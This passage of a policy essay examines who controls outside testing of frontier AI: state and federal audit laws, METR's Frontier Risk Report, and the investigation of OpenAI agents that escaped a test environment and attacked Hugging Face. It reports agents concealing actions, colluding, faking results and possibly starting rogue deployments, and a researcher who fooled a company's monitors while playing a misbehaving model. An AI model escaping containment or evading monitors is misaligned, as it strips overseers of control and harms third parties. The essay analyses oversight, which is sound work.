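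Removing the state standards probably gave evaluators more influence. Under the July version, they would have applied the commission's published standards, but under the final law they propose their own methods. The Business Software Alliance also complained that the bill had no meaningful criteria for judging whether those methods were technically sound.

Fathom therefore got its state-designated private evaluators but lost the legal protection that would have given developers a strong reason to hire them. It may also share credit for the law with the governor's expert panel, whose leaders came mainly from universities. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, traces the law to that panel. The panel can't have been the only source, since the bill passed its first Senate committee in April 2025, two months before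 the panel's final report. In 2019, years before Fathom took the idea to Sacramento, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed the basic model, in which governments license private regulators for AI.

### Illinois lets developers choose their auditors

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that from 2028 these developers must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls.

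The Act guarantees auditors a market, but it also requires each developer to write the safety framework it must follow, so the auditor largely checks a company against its own promises. A developer could set a weak threshold for biological risk, test for it exactly as promised and receive a clean report.

Legislators argued over who would qualify. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his neighbour from doing the audits, Capitol News Illinois reported. Later amendments required auditors to demonstrate competence, including technical expertise in frontier model safety, and delayed the audits from 2027 to 2028. According to Capitol News Illinois, the amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency, Anthropic and Secure AI, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation. Daniel Didech, the bill's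 sponsor in the Illinois House, defended the audit requirement by saying that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could do the work.

The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" comes from financial auditing, where it refers to an established body of rules. AI has no comparable rules yet. An accounting firm could argue that its professional standards meet the requirement, and an AI evaluator could argue that AEF-1, which evaluators wrote for themselves, counts as best practice. Whichever side prevails will have more influence over Illinois audits than anyone who helped draft the statute.

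The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) also endorsed the bill that became SB 315, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. AVERI began in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI. Its founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, defines four levels of assurance and argues that credible audits need deep, secure access to non-public information.

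According to Wilson Sonsini, the Illinois law gives auditors access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. This matches AVERI's main demand. But before AVERI existed, California's SB 53 had offered nearly the same access through an audit requirement that legislators dropped in 2025. Illinois also requires one kind of compliance audit rather than adopting AVERI's four levels. Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding or a rule that companies "can pay but not select" their auditors, whereas developers in Illinois both select and pay theirs.

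AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, though it accepts free use of models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In August it tested one of Google's models inside encrypted hardware, so that Google couldn't see the questions and AVERI couldn't see the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Google received a confidential report, and the public got no safety score. The test demonstrated a way for an auditor to get deep access without either side revealing its secrets. The Illinois law does not specify how to do this.

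The bill's easy passage makes AVERI's influence harder to detect. It passed 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Capitol News Illinois reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported it, and that Anthropic also backed a stricter rival bill with rules on children's safety. The industry was divided, since TechNet objected, but a bill supported by two leading developers might well have passed without help from a new research institute.

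### Bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. Under the draft, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license independent verification organizations (IVOs) and set their qualifications. Large frontier developers would have to hire an IVO twice a year. The draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits, except in cases of wilful misconduct, and override some state AI laws.

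Obernolte introduced a more detailed bill in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a third party every year to audit compliance with its own framework. The wording of this requirement is close to that of the Illinois law. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need assessments by a licensed IVO.

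The IVO would judge whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits but could cause a disaster costing $10 trillion (the numbers are invented). The model passes if an evaluator puts the chance of disaster at one in 1,000, for an expected loss of $10 billion, but fails if the evaluator puts it at one in 400, for an expected loss of $25 billion. No benchmark can establish which probability is right. The IVO would also have to estimate the benefits, which AI evaluators have little experience doing.

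Officials would have more control over these choices than in California. The Commerce Department would have to find every element of an applicant's plan adequate before licensing the applicant, and could ask expert panels for advice. It would also set minimum requirements for assessments. IVOs would have a reason to be strict, because they could lose their licence if a model they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had warned about the problem and the developer had ignored their advice.

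An IVO would also have to show that it was independent of the AI industry as a whole, whereas California requires independence only from the company under assessment. METR, which takes no funding from frontier developers, would probably meet this test more easily than a consultancy that sells them other services. A university group with research grants from AI companies might struggle to meet it.

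Under both the July bill and California's final law, applicants submit their "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies". The match is too close to be a coincidence. Fathom is one possible link, since its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, campaigned for the federal bill with Hadfield. But the phrase was not in the version of SB 813 that the California committee considered on 1 July. California's drafters may have taken it from Congress, or both groups may have used an older text.

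Freedman and Hadfield (2026) wrote in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, cybersecurity firms and major audit firms already had much of the necessary expertise. They described the bill as creating a market for independent verification. Such a market would give existing evaluators a large opportunity but also much larger competitors.

Anthropic also wanted compulsory testing. In 2024 it had argued that companies and governments should first experiment with outside testing to learn what worked. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted qualified third parties to test powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. He also wanted the government to be able to block a release. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would let evaluators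 publish their criticisms and receive some government funding. If Congress requires outside evaluation, Anthropic will have as good a claim to credit as Fathom or METR.

None of these proposals had become law by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December article in Transformer, reports that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. It also describes two newer proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Both would give the government a more direct role than the original IVO model did.

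Curi reported in September that the White House favoured letting the industry police itself and that some administration officials distrusted the existing safety groups. This is good evidence that research institutions do not have strong influence over federal policy. They had advised governments on testing for three years and had allies in both parties, yet they could not get the administration to make outside evaluation compulsory.

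### What the polls measure

Supporters of IVOs often cite public opinion. In Fathom's 2025 polling, which Kalkar and colleagues cite, 67% of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs and 70% considered them an important first step. Fathom also reported in 2025 that 56% trusted "independent subject matter experts" to develop safeguards. Fathom was promoting IVOs at the time, and few people would have heard of them before a pollster explained the idea. The answers therefore depend heavily on the explanation, and support might have been lower if it had mentioned that evaluators take fees from the companies they assess.

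Quinnipiac University, which wasn't promoting a bill, found in 2026 that 86% of Americans favoured compulsory "independent safety standards" for AI developers, even if these slowed AI down. This is better evidence that the public wants outside rules, but it doesn't show that people would rather have private evaluators than a government agency apply them.

Kalkar and colleagues also cite a survey by Smith, McKenzie and Jones (2026), whose respondents thought IVOs would be useful mainly where harm would be severe or hard to reverse, or where existing oversight was too weak. They rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification. But they thought combining IVOs with other forms of oversight would catch real harms at least as well as IVOs alone, so the survey only partly supports Fathom's model.

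### Catastrophes or everyday harm

Kalkar and colleagues think most of these measures direct evaluators to the wrong things. They argue that IVOs should assess AI systems where people use them, as well as models at frontier developers. The same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and only the second use may need an independent evaluation. A result for one version in one setting shouldn't automatically apply to another version or setting.

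Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, relied on an outside company for data about its automated system. When the state auditor asked for data, the agency failed to supply credible and complete records in time. Testing a frontier model for biological risk would not help prevent this sort of problem.

Of the eight measures that Kalkar and colleagues list, only the Illinois law, the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act concentrate on catastrophic risk. They are also the only three that require developers to undergo an outside assessment. The broader schemes in California, Connecticut and Ohio are voluntary. Evaluators that specialise in catastrophic risk can therefore expect the legal requirements to bring them paying clients, while those that study hiring software have to persuade each client to volunteer for an assessment.

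The narrow scope suits METR, SecureBio and Apollo Research, but they may not have caused it. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft bill that Anthropic circulated would let the government act only on an imminent catastrophic risk, with a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same figures. California's legislators removed audit requirements from bills on bias in health software and on companion chatbots. Companies' resistance to broad audits could explain the narrow scope even if evaluators did no lobbying.

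Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations, such as Humane Intelligence and the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, that could gain work if lawmakers broadened the scope. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has similar concerns about neglected harms. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. It also points to New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools. That law addressed an everyday harm, but the audits seem to have covered too little of it to change employers' behaviour much.

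People who would start with catastrophic risks can reply that some disasters can't be undone, while a wrongly rejected job applicant can appeal or sue. They can also point out that good evaluators are scarce and that regulators already deal with employment, health and consumer protection. They can cite real incidents from 2026 as well. Freedman and Hadfield describe how Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies and nobody noticed until Anthropic reviewed its records months later. Kalkar and colleagues partly agree, since they accept that existing rules or a developer's own tests are sometimes enough.

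This is a good argument for starting with the most severe risks, but a weaker one for limiting IVOs to them, because checking a benefits system and testing a model for biological risk need different specialists. Training more people to check benefits systems wouldn't necessarily take anyone away from testing for biological risk. Connecticut's pilot could provide some evidence, because its IVOs will assess AI systems against risks that the state chooses. If companies volunteer for it, the market for everyday evaluations may be larger than the federal bills assume.

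## What happens when companies decide who tests their models

No American law yet requires frontier developers to let outside evaluators examine their models, since the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028. Developers therefore control access, which is the best reason to think companies have more influence over evaluation than any institute does.

METR's record shows how much outside testing depends on companies' consent. METR lists 15 evaluation reports on its website, from March 2023 to September 2026. It produced 12 of them in partnership with developers, and all 12 cover models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three had no company involvement and cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. METR sometimes tests other companies' models after release without their help, but nobody outside a company can test its unreleased models without its help.

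### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, on the danger that AI agents working inside AI companies could escape their developers' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but xAI did not.

The four companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They also shared non-public information, such as how their staff use AI agents and which incidents they had noticed.

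METR negotiated the terms in advance, according to its lawyers, Neal & Leroy (2026). It wrote a private report for each company and a public one of more than 300 pages about the whole industry. Each company could approve which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control over the public report, according to METR's explanation, reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

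A company could therefore withhold evidence but not change METR's conclusions. Without the company's approval, METR could still write that monitoring was weak, but it might have to leave out the example that proved it, and readers would then have to take METR's word for it.

METR found that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also found that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR says its deep access let it state these limits without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

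One METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for three weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving model in a test that nobody could have run from outside. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. Anthropic would almost certainly have caught the researcher if it had also monitored the researcher's notes, which correspond to a model's chain of thought.

The report is good evidence that evaluators can publish unwelcome findings even when they depend on companies' consent. But the arrangement also made it easier for companies to consent. Four companies shared the criticism, and their individual assessments stayed private, so none risked looking bad alone. METR repeated the exercise between August and October 2026.

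### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, to analyse what the agents had done. Platformer pointed out that no law required OpenAI to do so.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain the terms of their investigation in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions that METR had published the day before in a proposal for investigating such incidents. OpenAI added the seventh, which asked whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That question was reasonable, but its answer could shift some blame from the models to the test.

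| Subject | Within the agreement | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the data from 7 July onwards | Related behaviour in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July |
| The agents | Which models took part, their instructions, actions, reasoning, concealment and collaboration, and the effect of the test | Whether similar incidents formed a pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things, and how training produced the behaviour |
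| OpenAI | Nothing | Its safeguards, the extent of the security breach, its own investigation and its planned remedies |

The agreement left out three questions about the agents, all of which METR had proposed. The public would have learned the most about OpenAI's other models from the answers to these questions.

Within these limits, OpenAI gave the investigators more access as the work went on. It had planned for two days on its premises, but after the investigators identified gaps in the data, it invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. They later received 1,196, selected by a simple rule that included any agent in contact with the agents' main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 different transcripts. The investigators also spoke in some depth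 with nine OpenAI researchers.

They checked whether OpenAI had left anything out by taking 100 random messages and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a good way to test a company's selection of data. But even if they had found a transcript for all 100 messages, up to about 3% of the messages could still have come from missing agents, at 95% confidence. The check also doesn't cover May, because OpenAI supplied no transcripts from that month.

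The investigators could not run the main model involved. They had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They acknowledged they could not rule out that it had misled them. A competitor's model might have been safer, but OpenAI probably would not have wanted its confidential transcripts on a competitor's servers.

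OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. To make this power visible, the investigators stated at the top of their report that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. In response to OpenAI's comments on the draft, they also made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. Outsiders can't judge how much those edits softened the report without seeing the earlier draft.

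### The dispute in Congress

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI released its own 37-page account on the same day as the investigators' 91-page one. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand, and checking it was outside their remit. OpenAI nonetheless pointed to their work when it answered questions from Representative Greg Casar on 31 August. In a reply from his office, Casar called the answer insufficient because it didn't include the agents' logs, which he had requested.

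Senators objected to the terms themselves. In a letter of 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), citing The New York Times, accused OpenAI of dictating the terms of the audit and allowing data from only a single week. The agreed period was 18 days, but the accusation is fair about the data. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Senator Josh Hawley complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details. He meant OpenAI's own report, so his complaint doesn't contradict the investigators' statement about theirs.

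OpenAI's critics also used the investigation. In his letter, Blumenthal cites METR's findings and calls the disclosures "chilling". METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on the incident on 30 September. Hjalmar Wijk, one of the three investigators, also sits on the EU's Scientific Panel, which discussed loss-of-control incidents in October. He could therefore have drawn on what he learned on OpenAI's premises when advising the EU, within the limits of confidentiality. OpenAI chose the dates and could redact the text, but it couldn't control how politicians used the result.

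### What the public version left out

METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In these reviews, Anthropic makes the argument and METR looks for weaknesses in it, which means a reviewer can miss a danger that the company never raised. In the Frontier Risk Report, by contrast, METR built its own case.

The reviews are useful evidence of influence because they record changes, which a count of committee seats could not show. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February, and a revised version on 3 March. METR (2026) published reviews of both, with an appendix on how the reviews differed. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument about the risk from AI that automates research. METR again issued an updated review, and expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly.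 In this case, an outside evaluator seems to have changed what a frontier developer published about its own risks.

METR's most important review, dated 20 October 2026 in the list in METR's *Updates*, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.) METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much harm rather than because of their training or safeguards. That reason will get weaker as models improve. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

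Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of the report. After reading them, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much. METR could warn readers about this, but readers couldn't judge the examples for themselves.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Access had been much narrower a year earlier. Outside groups that tested an Anthropic model before its release in autumn 2025 used the same kind of connection software developers use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Apollo Research and UK AISI received early versions. Evaluators could publish independently, but Anthropic reviewed the text first and could redact it.

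In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place outside evaluators within their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the company's commitment in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators who would have access comparable to an employee's. They could observe a model's training, follow decisions about its release and question staff. They could then check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and report incidents.

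Anthropic's first partner was Accenture, a large consultancy. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is responsible for the work. Faculty is the London firm that UK AISI had hired in 2024 to map attacks on AI safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's minimum would average $200 million a year, 20 times the budget of the American government's institute.

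On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive similar access. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio as an evaluator and was in early talks with Hugging Face. OpenAI had let one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spend three weeks attacking its internal monitoring system. They found several new vulnerabilities, which METR made public on 22 October.

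Anthropic takes this approach because it can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some information could help attackers, and some, such as how much computing power the company uses, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this material and give the public their reasoned conclusions. This is a sensible answer to a real problem, but outsiders then depend on the evaluators' judgement much more than if they could read the evidence themselves.

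Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The first contracts will probably serve as examples for later ones, so companies and the evaluators they choose are setting early practice in private. OpenAI also hopes to inform emerging standards, and its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends how to design outside tests. A university could publish equally good recommendations, but it couldn't try them on OpenAI's next model.

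### Who pays the evaluators

METR's rule against taking developers' money also covers donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its funding comes mainly from foundations and individual donors, with some support from UK AISI. A small part comes from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office on assessing loss of control. Loss of control was one of the six lots in the EU's 2025 tender, so METR may be among the contractors for that lot.

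METR still accepts free use of companies' models, and Wijk and colleagues estimated that they used about $400,000 worth during the six days of the OpenAI investigation. That is about half of 1% of the roughly $71 million in commitments METR raised in the six months to August 2026. METR could have paid to use GPT-5.6 Sol, which anyone can buy, but it couldn't have bought the transcripts or the right to work on OpenAI's premises. Refusing companies' money therefore protects METR's income if it annoys a developer, but the developer can still withdraw access.

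Accenture's position is different because Anthropic pays it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no equity in the company it assesses and doesn't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that Anthropic's fees are unlikely to be a big part of its income, so it could perhaps afford to lose them.

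The fees may matter less than the companies' other business with each other. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture formed a joint business group to help companies use Anthropic's model, Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on it. If Faculty, which Accenture owns, found that Claude was unsafe, the finding would damage a product that Accenture sells. Accounting firms faced a similar conflict when they sold consulting to the companies they audited. Accenture does know more than METR about how businesses use AI, and it can hire far more people.

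### What university researchers can see

University researchers usually work with the same products as paying customers. The terms of use often forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, but researchers have to try this to test whether the safeguards work. A company can close their accounts for this or, in principle, sue them.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to take legal action over good-faith safety research that follows rules on disclosing vulnerabilities. Under a technical one, they would also promise not to suspend the researchers' accounts. Universities or other independent bodies could help decide who qualifies, so that companies couldn't choose only friendly researchers. Software companies already make similar promises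 to people who look for security flaws.

The proposal would place little burden on companies. It carries some risk because a criminal could pose as a researcher, but independent checks on who qualifies would reduce it. However, a safe harbour mainly covers products that researchers can already use. It wouldn't give a professor a desk in a developer's office, an unreleased model or the developer's incident logs, so the professor still couldn't repeat what METR did at Anthropic.

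Academics have more freedom to publish, because a researcher who uses a public product doesn't have to show the company a draft. Other scientists can repeat the test until the company withdraws the model. Nobody can repeat the Hugging Face investigation without OpenAI's transcripts. *Science* published an editorial in 2026 on the general problem of findings that outsiders cannot check.

A university could in theory negotiate the same access as METR. It would have to accept confidentiality and redaction, which fit badly with academic publishing, and have staff ready to start within days. OpenAI and its investigators agreed on their questions on 29 July and published four weeks later, and many academics would have needed longer than that to hire a research assistant.

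### Whether evaluations end up serving the companies

Some critics go further and argue that even honest outside evaluators end up helping the companies they assess. Their argument has five steps.

1. Evaluators can't examine the most advanced models without their developers' consent.
2. Developers choose whom to admit and set the terms.
3. Evaluators who want to be admitted again avoid the questions and findings that would hurt developers most.
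4. Developers use the results to reassure officials and the public.
5. Outside evaluation therefore mainly protects developers from stricter rules.

The claim about consent is largely true, as METR's list of partnerships shows. Evaluators can answer that they learn a lot from released models, and METR's time horizon became famous partly through tests of them. But this answer is weaker now that the concern has shifted to how companies use agents internally, sometimes months before release.

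Developers set the terms of testing, but evaluators can bargain. METR supplied most of the questions for the OpenAI investigation and got more time and data than OpenAI had first offered. OpenAI also describes its usual external testing as open-ended, with outside teams using their own methods. A company that wants credit for openness needs an evaluator people trust, so a respected evaluator can ask for more than an unknown one.

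The central claim is that evaluators soften their criticism to protect their access, and METR's record counts against it. METR published its severe October review five days after Anthropic announced METR's new access, and published another review of Anthropic's work on 5 November. It had also criticised Anthropic in May, and Anthropic still gave it access in October.

Evaluators may hold back in ways that a published review doesn't show, such as by accepting a narrow set of questions or leaving a subject for later. Friendships and family ties between evaluators and developers could have a similar effect without anyone noticing.

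Companies could also get lenient results by choosing among honest evaluators. Suppose a company starts with five strict evaluators and five lenient ones (the numbers here are invented). In each review, a strict evaluator has a 60% chance of publishing serious criticism and a lenient one has a 20% chance. If the company never invites back anyone who criticises it, an average of 0.8 strict evaluators and 3.2 lenient ones remain after two rounds. The strict share has fallen from half to a fifth, although none of the evaluators changed their standards. Anthropic evidently hasn't treated METR this way, but another company could, and the public might never learn which evaluators it had stopped inviting.

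Developers use evaluations to reassure people, as OpenAI's reply to Casar shows. That attempt failed, as Casar still wanted the logs and Blumenthal used the investigators' findings to press OpenAI harder. A reassuring result might work better on officials who have less time to read the details.

Whether evaluations protect companies from stricter rules depends on what governments would do without evaluations. Governments might pass tougher laws, or they might know too little to act. Companies can cite voluntary evaluation as a reason not to make it compulsory. But Anthropic has asked for compulsory testing while inviting evaluators in, and METR has given senators evidence of how badly agents can behave. So even if one accepts all the earlier steps of the argument, they don't show that evaluations protect companies from stricter rules.

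METR has at times described its role more modestly than the companies that cite it. In an early post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. This modesty protects METR's reputation, but politicians and journalists can still call its work an audit, as Blumenthal did in his letter.

### Ways to reduce companies' control

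The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the safety frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lacked independent audits. Most proposals to fix this would no longer let companies choose who tests their models.

Pooled funding, which Brundage has also suggested, could let someone other than the developer choose the evaluators. The difficulty is deciding who would run the fund. If companies appointed its board, they would still select the evaluators, though less directly. Money doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since Anthropic expects to invest $200 million a year, nearly three times what METR raised in commitments in six months.

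METR wants companies to systematically track incidents in which agents defy their users' intentions, escape test environments or fake results, and wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It had already documented 44 such cases involving agents from major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Under its proposal, investigators could run the models involved and analyse training data, neither of which OpenAI allowed in August. METR has an interest in the proposal because it would be an obvious candidate for this work, but its experience at OpenAI is also the best argument for the proposal.

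The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, has proposed a clearing house. How much one would help depends on its powers. One that only collected and shared results would save evaluators from repeating each other's work, and might make it harder for a company to publicise its good results and keep quiet about the rest, but developers would still decide who tests what.

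A clearing house that also matched evaluators with developers could send a university group to one company and METR to another, apply the same confidentiality rules to both, and keep a record of refusals. That record would expose a company that kept rejecting strict evaluators. The clearing house might also help new evaluators, who now have to persuade a developer to trust them before they have a track record. But a single body holding several companies' secrets would be an attractive target for spies, and its staff could favour evaluators they already knew.

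A government could give such a body legal powers, as the EU has done for its AI Office. An American clearing house without similar powers could recommend an evaluator, but the developer could still refuse to give that evaluator access.
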